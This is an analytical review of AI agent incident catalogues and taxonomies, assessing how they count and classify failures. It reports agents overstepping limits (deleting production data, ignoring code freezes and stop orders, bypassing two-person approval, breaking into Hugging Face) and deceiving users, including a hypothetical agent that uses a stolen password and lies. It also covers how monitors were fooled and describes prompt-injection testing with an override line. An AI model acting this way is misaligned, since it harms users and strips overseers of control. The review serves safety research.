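Safety failures in the registry involve realised harm far more often than disclosed weaknesses do, but this difference mostly reflects what gets publicised. People disclose weaknesses to prevent harm, so disclosure usually comes before any harm occurs, while an agent that nearly deletes a database seldom makes the news. Only five of the 92 safety failures ended without realised harm. It is much more likely that near misses stay private than that accidents in general turn out so badly.

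A few of the disclosures and demonstrations were exceptions. In one demonstration, researchers' code ran on the machines of 16 people who had not agreed to take part. In one disclosure, the contents of private code repositories were retrieved from data stored by Microsoft's Copilot.

The curators' headline figure for realised harm is 24%, or 81 of the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted. It is lower than 38% because it covers only those records. Responsible disclosures and demonstrations make up 242 of the 336, so 24% is not the chance that an agent failure does damage.

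### Autonomy and harm

In the same 336 records, more autonomous agents seem to do more harm. The curators use four levels of autonomy and code the highest level an agent showed in the event, regardless of how the product is advertised. The lowest level is assistant, which includes EchoLeak because it worked during a conversation the user had started. Approval-gated agents, the next level, need a person's confirmation for an important step. Replit's agent was semi-autonomous because it ran several consequential commands without approval, but within a task its user had given it. A bot that chose and published social media posts with nobody checking them was fully autonomous.

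The share of records with realised harm is 8% for each of the two lowest levels of autonomy, 24% for semi-autonomous agents and 54% for fully autonomous ones. However, disclosures and demonstrations, which almost never involve realised harm, make up 92% of the records for assistants but only 44% for fully autonomous agents.

The curators check this with direct standardisation, which calculates what the harm shares would be if every level had the same mix of routes to publicity. For each level, they take the harm share within each route and weight it by how common that route is overall. They report the result for the full catalogue of 487 records, where the standardised shares are 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, so the rise largely disappears.

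These figures are not directly comparable with the first set, because the full catalogue includes 151 records that the 336 leave out, and most of those involve realised harm. The published counts allow the same calculation within the 336. For fully autonomous agents, realised harm occurred in 17 of 17 records from the wild, 13 of 16 safety failures, 1 of 20 disclosures and 1 of 6 demonstrations. Weighting these by each route's share of the 336 records (17%, 11%, 49% and 23%, respectively) gives a total of about 32%.

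| Autonomy level | Harm share in the 336 records | Disclosures and demonstrations among them | Harm share in the 336, adjusted | Harm share in all 487, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 7 of 83 (8%) | 92% | 23% | 42% |
| Approval-gated | 2 of 25 (8%) | 92% | 28% | 41% |
| Semi-autonomous | 40 of 169 (24%) | 69% | 22% | 34% |
| Fully autonomous | 32 of 59 (54%) | 44% | 32% | 45% |

Holding the population constant closes most of the gap, though fully autonomous agents still have the highest figure. The remaining difference is fragile, because their figure would drop from 32% to 26% without the harm in one disclosure and one demonstration. The approval-gated row is even weaker evidence, as it contains only one event in the wild and one safety failure.

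But the adjustment does not rule out an effect of autonomy on harm either, because autonomy may affect how incidents become public. An agent that works alone for hours has more chances to cause an accident, and accidents reach the public as safety failures. If so, autonomy causes harm partly by causing more safety failures, and an adjustment that gives every autonomy level the same number of them removes some of the effect it was meant to measure. To test this, we would need to know how many hours agents ran at each level, which the registry does not record.

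### Failures without an attacker

The registry's most useful finding concerns safety tests rather than harm. Many of these tests check whether an agent resists attackers. *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024), an early example, pairs 17 ordinary requests with 62 hostile instructions to make 1,054 cases. In one, the user asks for reviews of a dentist, and a review contains a hidden instruction to book an appointment. If the agent books it, the attack has succeeded. An agent running on GPT-4 failed in 24% of cases, and in 47% when the researchers added a line telling it to ignore all earlier instructions. Those figures are for models of that time, but the comparison depends on the design of the test.

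The registry's curators sorted the benchmark's 1,054 cases into the registry's categories. The cases cover only three of its 12 kinds of system, with 434 for office assistants, 434 for browser agents and 186 for coding agents. Even this somewhat overstates the coverage, because all the cases run in the same generic test program, and the curators assigned each one to the kind of real system it most resembles. Every case also depends on an attacker. The registry's 92 safety failures involved no attacker, so a model could pass the whole benchmark without being tested for mistakes such as the Replit deletion.

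This is a fair criticism of relying on such a benchmark alone, but not of InjecAgent itself, which Zhan and colleagues designed to test attacks. The published counts imply that 44 of the 92 failures involved physical machines that do not run on generative AI, which no test of office software would cover. Generative agents acted in 38 of the 92. The gap is real but smaller than the headline figure, and a single benchmark from 2024 cannot show how well today's tests cover accidents.

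The curators suggest testing for accidents by varying the workload, the state of the system, the agent's permissions and the means of recovery, with no hostile text. One such test would be to rerun the PocketOS agent's task in settings with different weak points. They add that the number of records of each kind should not decide which tests come first, since the numbers depend on who publishes.

### Why the registry cannot rate controls

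The registry has a field for safeguards, but its curators say it can't be used to show which ones work. For 390 of the 487 records (80%), the source gives no information about whether a control worked. Among the rest, failures probably outnumber successes because people seldom report a control that worked. The registry also doesn't record how many similar agents ran with the same control and had no incident.

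It is even harder to find out what an agent could access, which decided the outcome for PocketOS. The registry's field for the tools an agent could reach is "unknown" in all 487 records. For most cases, security teams will not find what an agent could touch or whether a safeguard held, although Enkrypt AI tells them they can look this up. The company also suggests that researchers could use the data to "measure trends", but the curators warn in their own analysis that media attention, regulation and researchers' tools change over time. The 2026 records also stop in early September, so a simple comparison of years would be misleading.

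The registry is more useful for finding cases than for counting them. A firm about to give an agent access to its email can look for failures in similar systems, read the sources and ask whether its own safeguards would have helped.

The curators declare that their employer sells agent-security products and that this could affect what they collect and how they code it. In August, the software company Anaconda (2026) announced that it had bought Enkrypt AI and reported that Enkrypt AI had found weaknesses in 73% of the 25,000 servers it had scanned that supply agents with tools. A business like this benefits if customers think of agent incidents as security problems. The headline results do not obviously serve that interest, since the curators keep demonstrations out of the harm figures and draw attention to failures that no attacker caused. Any bias is more likely to come from the choice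 to classify incidents by a list of security risks, since many of its entries presuppose an attacker. A process for correcting records independently of the company had not yet started when the curators froze the data.

### A taxonomy drawn from the general repositories

For *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) searched the 3,754 records that AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database held in June, rather than gathering new cases. They looked for 98 agent products by name, for records tagged as "agentic", and for titles containing "agent" or "bot". This gave 979 records, or 950 without duplicates. They then removed 135 that did not involve a deployed agent, 52 in which the agent had caused no actual failure or harm, and 68 in which the problem did not arise between the agent and the people using or meeting it, leaving 695.

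Their checks were stronger than the registry's in one respect, because two researchers independently coded 139 of the incidents. Agreement was 0.74 to 0.93 for the kinds of failure and 0.95 for autonomy, where 1 is perfect agreement. They also sampled 280 records that their search had passed over and found that 23 belonged in the study. If that sample is typical, the search missed about 230 incidents, or roughly a quarter of the relevant ones in the two repositories. All 23 fitted the existing categories, which suggests that the omissions affect the counts more than the categories.

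Wang and colleagues sort what went wrong between the agent and people into 12 kinds of failure, and one incident can have several. "High autonomy" here means that the agent takes the lead while people only delegate, approve or watch.

| Kind of failure | Incidents | At high autonomy | Example at high autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear agent role | 88 | 25 | Cursor's support bot, posing as "Sam", invents a company policy |
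| Unclear origin of information | 224 | 40 | GitHub Copilot allegedly copies code without naming its licence |
| Limited visibility | 38 | 19 | An agent tidying a desktop removes a folder of family photographs |
| Insufficient control | 81 | 36 | Replit's agent ignores a code freeze |
| Boundary violation | 261 | 91 | Asked to find cheap eggs, OpenAI's Operator buys some |
| Failure goes undetected | 152 | 38 | Lovable's agent writes a faulty access check that reaches over 170 apps |
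| No timely intervention | 60 | 54 | The PocketOS deletion |
| Failed stop or handover | 42 | 17 | An OpenClaw agent keeps deleting emails after orders to stop |
| No effective repair | 42 | 20 | Google's Antigravity agent wipes a drive, bypassing the recycle bin |
| Behaviour drifts over time | 56 | 13 | A Claude agent running a vending business cuts its prices to zero |
| Delegated authority grows | 44 | 28 | Amazon's Kiro agent inherits an engineer's permissions |
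| Unhealthy dependence | 54 | 5 | A Tesla driver stops supervising Autopilot |

The word "agent" is much broader here than in the registry's main analysis. Of the 695 incidents, 453 are at low autonomy, and many of these involve chatbots that only talk. The other 242 are a closer count of incidents involving software that acts unattended, though even these include driver assistance in cars.

PocketOS falls under "no timely intervention" in this scheme, and the OWASP codes would probably place it under identity abuse. The first label suggests adding a delay or an approval step, and the second suggests using a narrower token. The PocketOS case supports both fixes, so anyone who consults only one of the lists will miss one of them.

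The Kiro case shows that a control can be in place and still not prevent an incident. Amazon's cloud division required two people to approve changes to live systems. In December 2025, an engineer assigned Kiro, a coding agent, to fix a bug, and the agent inherited the engineer's elevated access and bypassed the approval requirement. It then deleted and recreated an environment, and one service in mainland China was down for about 13 hours. Someone filling in a table of controls could make a case for marking two-person approval as present, absent or failed.

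Wang and colleagues conclude that lowering an agent's autonomy changes the form of a failure more than its kind, since all 12 kinds occur at both low and high autonomy. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds because they built the categories from a collection of mostly low-autonomy cases, and they acknowledge that a collection weighted towards autonomous agents might have produced different ones. The high-autonomy incidents are also mostly recent, so a difference between the levels may partly be a difference between older and newer products. Like the registry's curators, they do not treat their counts as estimates of how often failures happen in use.

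They recommend that repositories record an agent's level of autonomy, how many actions it took after the last human input, whether there was a checkpoint, whether anyone could undo the result, and who bore the harm. The registry already has fields for autonomy, safeguards and reversibility, but the safeguards and reversibility fields are mostly empty because public sources rarely include that information. More fields will help only if the companies that hold the logs and settings release the information needed to fill them.

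## Two studies of which safeguard would have stopped the failure

The Agent Incident Registry and Wang and colleagues' taxonomy mostly record what went wrong. Two other projects from 2026 classify failures by what could have stopped them, in effect applying the what-if test from the PocketOS case to dozens of incidents. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) classifies each failure by which layer of a company's controls should have interrupted it. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, grades each case by how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. Both collections include events that harmed nobody.

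### Four layers of control

Telukunta and colleagues argue that approving a conventional program amounts to approving its behaviour, because the program does what its designers tested. An agent, however, chooses its own steps, and its behaviour also depends on the other agents and people around it. They therefore divide governance into four layers, Control, Adaptive, Supervisory and Engineering (CASE), and borrow the methods for each from an older field.

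| Layer | What it covers | Older field | Examples of controls | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent doing one task | Control theory, used in thermostats and autopilots | Narrow permissions, spending caps, a switch that cuts the agent off | The agent drifts from its task |
| Groups of agents | Agents that share memory, tools or messages | Complex adaptive systems, the study of how markets or ant colonies produce patterns nobody planned | A register of which agents depend on which; different underlying models for critical steps | One agent's error spreads to others |
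| Human supervision | People and the agents they oversee | Cybernetics, the theory of regulation | Approval of high-risk actions, ways to undo them, alerts that go straight to a senior person | People approve things they have no time to read |
| Fleet operations | All of an organisation's agents | Site reliability engineering, the practice of running large online services | Staged releases, rollback, drills with deliberate faults | Quality declines without anyone noticing |

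The framework lists 36 kinds of control across the four layers and sets a numerical condition for some layers. For groups, Telukunta and colleagues want *k*, the average number of further failures that one failure triggers, to stay below 1 even under the heaviest load. If *k* is 0.5, an initial failure leads to an average of two failures in total, including the first (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on). If *k* is 0.9, the average total is ten. If *k* is 1 or more, only the number of connected agents limits the spread.

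Supervision requires that the range of situations staff can handle, multiplied by the help from tools such as automated triage, at least match the range of things the agents may do at their busiest. For fleet operations, a company sets an error budget. If it tolerates one bad decision in a hundred, the budget for 10,000 decisions is 100 bad ones, and the agents lose independence as they use it up.

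These conditions suggest that incidents could grow faster than the number of agents. Ten agents that can all interfere with each other form 45 pairs, while a hundred form 4,950, or 110 times as many. Telukunta and colleagues call one consequence the "zero-touch deployment paradox", meaning that the better a company becomes at releasing agents automatically, the sooner it has more than its staff can supervise.

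The argument depends on how connected the agents are. If agents share nothing, there are no such pairs, and total risk grows only in proportion to the number of agents. Telukunta and colleagues concede that the risk from interactions is hard to estimate in a working system, and they give no measured value of *k* for any real company.

### The earliest-layer rule

They tested the framework on 62 failures: 35 from the AI Incident Database, 26 from published accounts by companies and researchers, and one from MIT's AI Risk Repository. A case qualified if an agent had planned and used tools over several steps and the source explained how the failure happened. They excluded robots, self-driving cars and laboratory simulations, but included attacks demonstrated on live products.

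Five of the failures date from 2023, nine from 2024, 37 from 2025 and 11 from the first seven months of 2026. Telukunta and colleagues describe this record as accelerating, but the 2026 rate is about 1.6 a month, roughly half the 2025 rate. Both the rise and the fall are weak evidence about agents, because detailed accounts take time to appear and the collection contains only failures that somebody explained well.

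They assign a failure to the single-agent layer if a correctly designed agent, including its permissions and limits, would have prevented it. It belongs to the group layer if it required agents to interact, and to supervision if a person was in a position to step in but lacked the capacity, information or authority. It belongs to operations if the problem lay in deployment, rollback, cost or missing monitoring. Often several layers apply. The primary layer is then the earliest one that would have interrupted the chain of events had it worked properly, and the other contributing layers are secondary.

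The PocketOS deletion would go to the single-agent layer because a narrower token would have prevented it. The framework lists human approval and an undo period under supervision, so they could appear only as secondary controls. In the earlier what-if test, at least four controls would each probably have been enough, and this rule puts the narrower token first because of its position in the list.

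| Layer | Primary layer | Primary or secondary layer |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 52 (84%) | 53 (85%) |
| Groups of agents | 7 (11%) | 17 (27%) |
| Human supervision | 2 (3%) | 43 (69%) |
| Fleet operations | 1 (2%) | 49 (79%) |

More than one layer was involved in 51 of the 62 failures (82%). Before coding, Telukunta and colleagues predicted that groups or supervision would be the primary layer in a substantial share of failures, but this was true of only 15%. They acknowledge that the prediction failed and attribute this to the coding rule, which pushes cases into the first layer by design.

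That explanation is right, and it makes the 84% nearly useless for showing where the problems are. "A correctly designed agent" is a generous standard. The same rule would attribute most road accidents to drivers, because a perfect driver would avoid most accidents even at a badly marked junction. The ranking also depends on which end of the list the coder starts from. With the same codes, treating the last layer involved as primary, instead of the first, would assign 49 failures to fleet operations and at most 11 to the single agent.

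Telukunta and colleagues rely more on the 82%, and conclude that a company that controls only its individual agents leaves whole classes of failure unaddressed. A sceptic could argue from the same data that a company with a small budget should buy good single-agent controls first, because they would have stopped 52 of the 62 failures. The best reply is that no control works every time. If narrow permissions and an attentive supervisor each stop nine failures in ten, and they fail independently, only one failure in a hundred gets through. But this is a general argument for having several layers, and it doesn't depend on the 62 incidents.

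### How far the coders agreed

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 read the sources for 363 candidate cases and extracted features of each failure, and a fixed set of rules mapped those features to layers. The first author then settled the disagreements. Telukunta and colleagues checked the result by running Claude twice with differently worded prompts and giving one of those prompts to OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra.

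They report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two coders agree beyond what chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.83 between the two prompts to Claude and 0.643 between the two models. The two models agreed on 331 of the 363 cases, or 91%. But the coders rejected most candidates as not being agent failures, and the published figures imply that two coders rejecting cases at that rate would agree about 75% of the time by chance. Correcting for chance agreement gives (0.91 − 0.75) / (1 − 0.75), or about 0.64.

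Most of the 32 disagreements between the models were about whether a case belonged in the study. Reviewing them led the first author to add 13 failures that the first process had left out. The first author later removed one, which brought the collection from 50 to 62. Because most disagreements were about inclusion, 0.643 mostly measures agreement about what an agent failure is, and much less whether two coders would name the same missing safeguard.

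The 82% depends on the secondary layers, which have much weaker support. For each failure, Telukunta and colleagues compared the two models' lists of secondary layers by dividing the number of layers on both lists by the number on either. If one model lists supervision and operations and the other lists only operations, the overlap is one half. The overlap averaged 0.173. The models might still agree that something besides the single agent contributed, so the 82% could still hold. The 69% for supervision and 79% for operations are less secure, because they depend on which layers the coders named.

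Other studies suggest that how well coders agree depends on the kind of question. Wang and colleagues' two human coders agreed closely on how autonomous an agent was and what kind of failure had occurred, while MIT's two experts agreed only weakly on severity. The samples differ, so this comparison is only suggestive. But it makes sense that coders agree more about what happened, which the source usually describes, than about how bad it was or what would have helped, which they have to judge for themselves.

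Two coders can also agree on a wrong answer. Telukunta and colleagues acknowledge that two prompts to one model are not independent coders, which is why they also used a model from a second company. But both models read the same accounts and applied the same rules, so a misleading source would probably mislead both, which would be a common-cause failure.

Models may be especially easy to mislead when the source includes an agent's own account of what it did. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI software, METR used AI models to help investigate. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, found that the agents' reasoning often swayed these models, and he called the analysis "very credulous". The agent's apology could similarly sway a model that coded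 the PocketOS deletion.

Engineers could run a firmer test by rebuilding the situation, adding one control at a time and running the agent repeatedly. This would measure whether each control stops the failure. Adding more coders would not, because kappa only measures how closely they agree on whether a control would have stopped it.

### The missing controls for groups of agents

In their second study, Telukunta and colleagues examined whether companies can buy the controls the framework recommends. They read the public documentation of 22 products for running agents and scored each product on each layer. Coverage was "full" if the documentation described at least one of the layer's controls in detail, and "partial" if it claimed one with little detail.

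| Type of product | Products | Single agent | Groups of agents | Human supervision | Fleet operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters and gateways that check what agents send and receive | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Monitoring and evaluation | 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Software for building and running agents | 7 | 6 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| All | 22 | 11 | 0 | 8 | 9 |

The table shows how many products had full coverage. None had it for groups of agents, and only three had partial coverage, although one well-described control out of eight would have been enough for "full". A company that buys a filter and a monitoring product, which the paper calls the mainstream combination, gets almost no full coverage of supervision and none of groups of agents.

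The products may do more than their documentation describes, and Telukunta and colleagues chose the eight group controls themselves. One of these controls is an alarm for a change in how far errors usually spread, which a supplier could hardly offer before customers had enough connected agents to produce a pattern. The researchers accept that few companies yet run large groups of agents, so there may be no products for these controls because there are no buyers. They answer that the group layer was already involved in 27% of the failures, but ten of those 17 cases rest on secondary codes, on which the two models mostly disagreed.

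The third study is the weakest. It scores 35 publicly described agent deployments from 0 to 1 on each of four layers, using case studies, engineering blogs, conference talks and job advertisements. All 35 ended up in the lowest of five maturity levels, which covers overall scores below 0.25. The overall score is 0.6 times the lowest layer's score plus 0.4 times the average of all four. Of the 35 deployments, 28 scored 0 on the layer for groups of agents and 0.25 on the other three, for an overall score of 0.075. A deployment that scores 0 for groups would need to average about 0.83 on the other three layers to leave the lowest level.

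So the result depends almost entirely on the zeros, which come from a rule that counts a control as absent if no public document shows it. Companies have little reason to publish a map of which agents depend on which, since it would help an attacker. Some of the 35 systems also merely use tools, and a score for governing groups of agents means little for any of those with only one agent.

Telukunta and colleagues calculate that if none of 35 deployments has a control, the true share in the population those deployments represent is probably below 8.6%, or roughly 3 divided by 35. This bound accounts for sampling chance but not for controls that companies keep private. They write that they have run a mechanism for every one of the framework's principles at the scale of a Fortune 50 company, and their reference design includes a register of how agents are connected. So at least one large firm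 apparently has a control that none of the 35 deployments shows.

They caution that the scores are lower bounds and that their studies support the structure of the framework more than the exact figures, but the paper's abstract and conclusion present the gap as a fact about what companies do. The study supports only the narrower claim that companies do not publicly describe controls on groups of agents. That is a problem for outsiders trying to judge systemic risk, even if some of the controls exist.

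### METR's scale of overreach and deception

METR's catalogue covers how agents behave and does not classify a company's controls. METR began it for the Frontier Risk Report, an assessment of the agents that AI companies used internally in February and March 2026. By June it listed 44 incidents in which an agent acted clearly against its user's intention. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* still gave the number as 44 after the Hugging Face break-in became public in July.

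METR scores each incident on two scales, overreach and deception. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives examples such as breaking out of a closed test environment or using resources the agent was not meant to have. Overreach resembles an out-of-scope effect, but the agent must also have known it was exceeding its scope. Deception covers the steps an agent took to avoid detection, such as lying to users, erasing evidence or choosing a method because it was less likely to be noticed.

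Each scale has four tiers, based on the level of oversight needed to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within the bounds of its task. Further up, it subverts routine security or monitoring, and in the top tier it resists people who are actively investigating it or trying to shut it down. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 then ranks the incidents within each tier by how hard it would have been for a person to go as far and how hard it would have been to discover the deception reliably. Seven of the incidents come from Anthropic's own report on that model, but because the model only ranks cases within a tier, any leniency towards its own behaviour could not move a case to a lower tier.

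It is sometimes impossible to judge whether an agent acted "knowingly". If the PocketOS agent's own explanation was true, it used a token it should not have used but did not knowingly delete live data. METR has the transcripts for incidents from its own tests, but it says that public accounts of other incidents often contain very little information, which makes them harder to grade.

| Where METR found the incidents | Number | How it chose them |
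|---|---|---|
| METR's own tests of models' abilities | 18 | The most interesting of more than 100 cases of successful cheating, after a quick review |
| Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models | 21 | Every incident described in enough detail |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 | Every incident described in enough detail |
| Companies taking part in the assessment, which shared them anonymously | 2 | Whatever the companies chose to share |

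Nearly half of the catalogue comes from Anthropic's reports, which reflects how much Anthropic publishes more than how its agents compare with others. None of the 24 public incidents comes from Google or Meta, which also took part in the assessment. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. Its own 18 cases come from capability tests in which the agents cheated unprompted, and it believes most of the public incidents happened in real use.

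In 25 of the 44 incidents, the agent both overreached and deceived. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. Overall, METR thinks agents facing hard tasks routinely overreach or deceive to finish the task or appear to have finished it. It knows of no agent that took egregious steps to gain lasting power outside artificial scenarios. If that is right, the incidents look more like an employee cutting corners than a planned takeover, and more agents doing harder work would probably produce more of them.

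### Would routine monitoring have caught them?

METR found that none of the 44 agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence in its logs, and concluded that routine monitoring could have caught every incident if the companies had applied it.

The way the incidents were collected partly explains this finding. The catalogue includes only incidents that somebody noticed and wrote down, so it would miss an agent that erased its tracks. METR acknowledges this and warns that there may be much more severe incidents that companies did not report or catch. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI's agents moved through several systems for two months before anyone realised.

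There are also many unpublished cases. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026), citing Axios, reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were reviewing tens of thousands of incidents in which their models had bypassed monitors and guardrails. The companies facilitate such behaviour for internal safety testing, and Axios's sources said most of the test results are not public and are not known to have caused tangible harm. METR would exclude any test meant to provoke such behaviour, so the two totals are not comparable. Still, 44 cases chosen for interest or detail cannot show what share of the tens of thousands would have been easy to catch.

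METR's condition, "if applied", matters too, because monitoring may not cover everything. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* reports an estimate that only about 75% to 94% of OpenAI's internal traffic from its stronger agents was eligible for monitoring. At Anthropic, a METR researcher spent some weeks posing as a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR adds that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming, as they can read an AI's written reasoning. It therefore thinks current models would find it very hard to beat these monitors, though this depends on the models continuing to reason in words that a monitor can read.

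Catching an agent is also different from stopping it, and no alert could have saved a database that was deleted in nine seconds. METR's tiers deliberately cover the oversight needed to do either. Catching the agent is usually enough when it lies in a report, but the company needs a control that acts before a deletion or payment goes through.

### One failure under both schemes

Suppose a company asks an agent to prepare 300 invoices for payment by five o'clock. One of them lacks a manager's approval. The agent finds the manager's password in an old email, approves the invoice itself and reports that the manager did so. A clerk signs off all 300 in ten minutes, and a second agent pays £40,000. The login record shows what happened.

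Under CASE, the primary layer is the single agent, because narrower access to the mailbox would have stopped the failure. The secondary layers are groups of agents and supervision, because the second agent relied on the first one's approval and the clerk had no time to check. A coder might add operations if nobody had set up an alert for unusual logins. On METR's scales, the agent overreached by using somebody else's password to get past a safeguard, and it deceived its user with a false statement that a quick check of the login record would expose.

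| Change to the story | Primary layer in CASE | METR's grading |
|---|---|---|
| None | Single agent | Some overreach, some deception |
| The agent admits whose password it used | Single agent | Same overreach, no deception |
| The agent also deletes the login record | Single agent | Much more serious deception |
| The money goes to a swindler and the company fails | Single agent | Unchanged |
| The first agent marks the invoice "ready" and the second takes this to mean "approved" | Groups of agents | Not included, because neither agent knowingly went against anyone's wishes |

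The CASE code is the same whether the agent admits what it did or destroys the evidence. That makes sense for choosing a control, because narrower access to the mailbox would help in both cases, but the code would be a poor guide for a regulator trying to decide whether agents are becoming more dangerous. METR's grades do differ between the two cases, but they do not cover the last version of the story, a kind of failure that could spread through a sector without any agent misbehaving. Neither scheme records the size of the loss, so a policymaker cannot use either one to see which failures cause the largest losses.

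CASE gives policymakers a list of evidence to ask for. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems, and Telukunta and colleagues suggest that auditors ask companies to calculate whether their supervisors can keep up with their agents. The idea is sensible, but the calculation needs a measure of how varied the agents' behaviour is. They admit this is hard to estimate, and a company could choose a measure that lets it pass. For now, auditors would do better to ask for simpler evidence from the same list, such as timed drills in which staff actually stop an agent.

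A regulator could use METR's scale to require a report whenever an agent subverts monitoring, even if no one was harmed, and an outside investigation whenever one resists shutdown. METR's president, Chris Painter, asked senators at a September hearing for more public information about unwanted agent behaviour, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026). He also warned that agents work so fast and in such numbers that people often cannot supervise them in detail, so companies use AI to monitor AI.

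A scale like this can also be informative without exposure figures. One well-documented case of an agent erasing its logs would show that agents can do this and disprove the claim that routine monitoring could catch every known case.

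## The Loss of Control Observatory: why reported incidents are rising

Most of the lists described so far depend on a company, researcher or journalist to publish an account. The Loss of Control Observatory, run by the London think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, instead searches X (formerly Twitter) for screenshots that users post when they catch an AI system lying to them or ignoring an order. The UK government's AI Security Institute paid for the prototype. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) found nearly five times as many incidents in the last month of the study as in the first. Common Dreams reported this as chatbots "increasingly going rogue", but reports can increase for other reasons.

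Shaffer Shane and colleagues define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, meaning that an AI system does something its user or developer does not want and hides it. Both are hard to prove from a screenshot, so they count "scheming-related" behaviour, which requires only one of the two. For example, a coding agent that deletes a folder against its user's instructions counts even if it admits this immediately. Their "incidents" need not cause harm, and some are conversations with ordinary chatbots.

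### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

The search covered 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 and collected 3,391,950 posts. Each post named an AI system, contained a word or phrase suggesting scheming ("sandbag", "without permission") or alarm ("yikes"), and included an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap language model, instructed to keep borderline cases, then removed posts that were clearly about something else, leaving 183,420 (5.4%).

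Claude Opus 4.6 read these posts and their images and scored each from 0 to 9 for the strength and credibility of the evidence. Its instructions were to exclude jokes, advertising and cases in which the user had tricked the system into misbehaving, and to assume an ordinary error when in doubt. Of these posts, 895 scored at least 5, and merging those about the same event left 698 incidents.

| Score | Incidents | Meaning, in brief |
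|---|---|---|
| 5 | 516 | Clear evidence, but partial, minor or of doubtful credibility |
| 6 | 152 | Strong evidence of behaviour limited in scope |
| 7 | 29 | Strong, verifiable evidence that would concern a sceptical expert |
| 8 | 1 | As for 7, but more severe, more strategic or both misaligned and covert |
| 9 | 0 | Unambiguous evidence of serious, covert, strategic behaviour |

Three-quarters of the incidents therefore score at the threshold, which by definition allows for some weakness. The score is also a poor guide to damage, which Claude rated separately. Most of the harm was small or reversible. In one exception, Claude Code ran a command that wiped out a live system holding two and a half years of student submissions. In another, an agent that controlled the treasury of a cryptocurrency token gave a stranger about $270,000 worth of tokens, far more than requested, and the token's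 price fell by 60%. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that poor understanding of instructions may explain these serious cases better than scheming does.

To check the scoring, two expert reviewers rated 52 posts using the same rubric. Their agreement was 0.70 on a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The researchers then ran nine language models three times each and compared their ratings with the reviewers' consensus. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed most closely, at 0.77.

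The check shows that Claude judges posts much as the experts do, but not that the events happened, because the reviewers saw the same screenshots. The 52 posts were also chosen to include examples of each behaviour, whereas only about one in 200 screened posts scored 5 or more. Genuine cases are so rare that if Claude wrongly gave a 5 or more to just 0.2% of the other posts, about 365 of the 895 reports (40%) would be false. A set of 52 posts is too small to reveal such an error rate. Checking a random sample of the 895 by hand would be more informative.

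Merging duplicate posts also caused some trouble. It worked well for the most viral story, in which an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source program for personal agents, kept deleting Summer Yue's emails after she told it to stop. The 112 posts about it became one incident. The software also merged five posts about Replit, which a later review split into five incidents. The researchers describe two of the five as the deletion of a production database with more than 1,200 executives' records during a code freeze. This matches the SaaStr deletion of July 2025, which happened before the study began but apparently counts once in October and once in December. Two more concern the same wiped codebase, and the fifth is a round-up of several agents' mistakes.

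The count can also merge separate events into one. Eleven posts about Claude deleting a user's home directory count as one incident although they span 90 days, and elsewhere the reviewers treated a span of more than 60 days as a sign of separate events. Neither kind of error is large enough to create a fivefold rise, but both show that the count follows the dates of posts rather than events.

### The matplotlib incident

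The only incident with a score of 8 took place in February 2026. An agent running on OpenClaw proposed a change to the code of matplotlib, a Python library with about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the library, rejected the change. The agent then wrote and published a blog post that named him and accused him of "gatekeeping" and "prejudice". Some posts on X also reported that it had submitted the code again under another persona.

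Shambaugh described the episode on his own blog. The agent's owner later shared its system prompt, which did not explicitly ask for an attack. Shaffer Shane and colleagues conclude that the agent decided on its own to attack as a way to get its code accepted. Their evidence is better here than for most of their incidents because people on both sides gave accounts. But the owner, who had a reason to look blameless, supplied the prompt, and a prompt can encourage stubbornness without ordering an attack. Apart from the reported second persona, the agent hid very little, so the case is a better example of misalignment than of scheming.

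The what-if test from the PocketOS case gives two different answers here. Human review kept the code change out of matplotlib, but nothing stopped the agent from publishing the blog post. The agent's owner could have required approval before it published anything, but Shambaugh could not have prevented the post. A crosswalk should therefore record one control that worked and one that was probably absent. The Observatory's records have fields for the model, company, harm, and degree of misalignment and covertness, but none for controls, so somebody would have to add both entries by hand.

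### What a fivefold rise is made of

Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare two 32-day periods. To check whether people were simply talking more about AI, they also count the posts that passed screening and the posts that mention AI with a negative reaction.

| Series | 12 Oct to 12 Nov 2025 | 9 Feb to 12 Mar 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9 times |
| Posts that passed screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7 times |
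| Negative posts about AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3 times |

Reported incidents grew by about 47% a month over the whole period. Growth is still about 27% a month in a statistical model that holds the volume of both kinds of post constant. Random variation is very unlikely to explain either figure, but a significance test cannot show what caused the growth.

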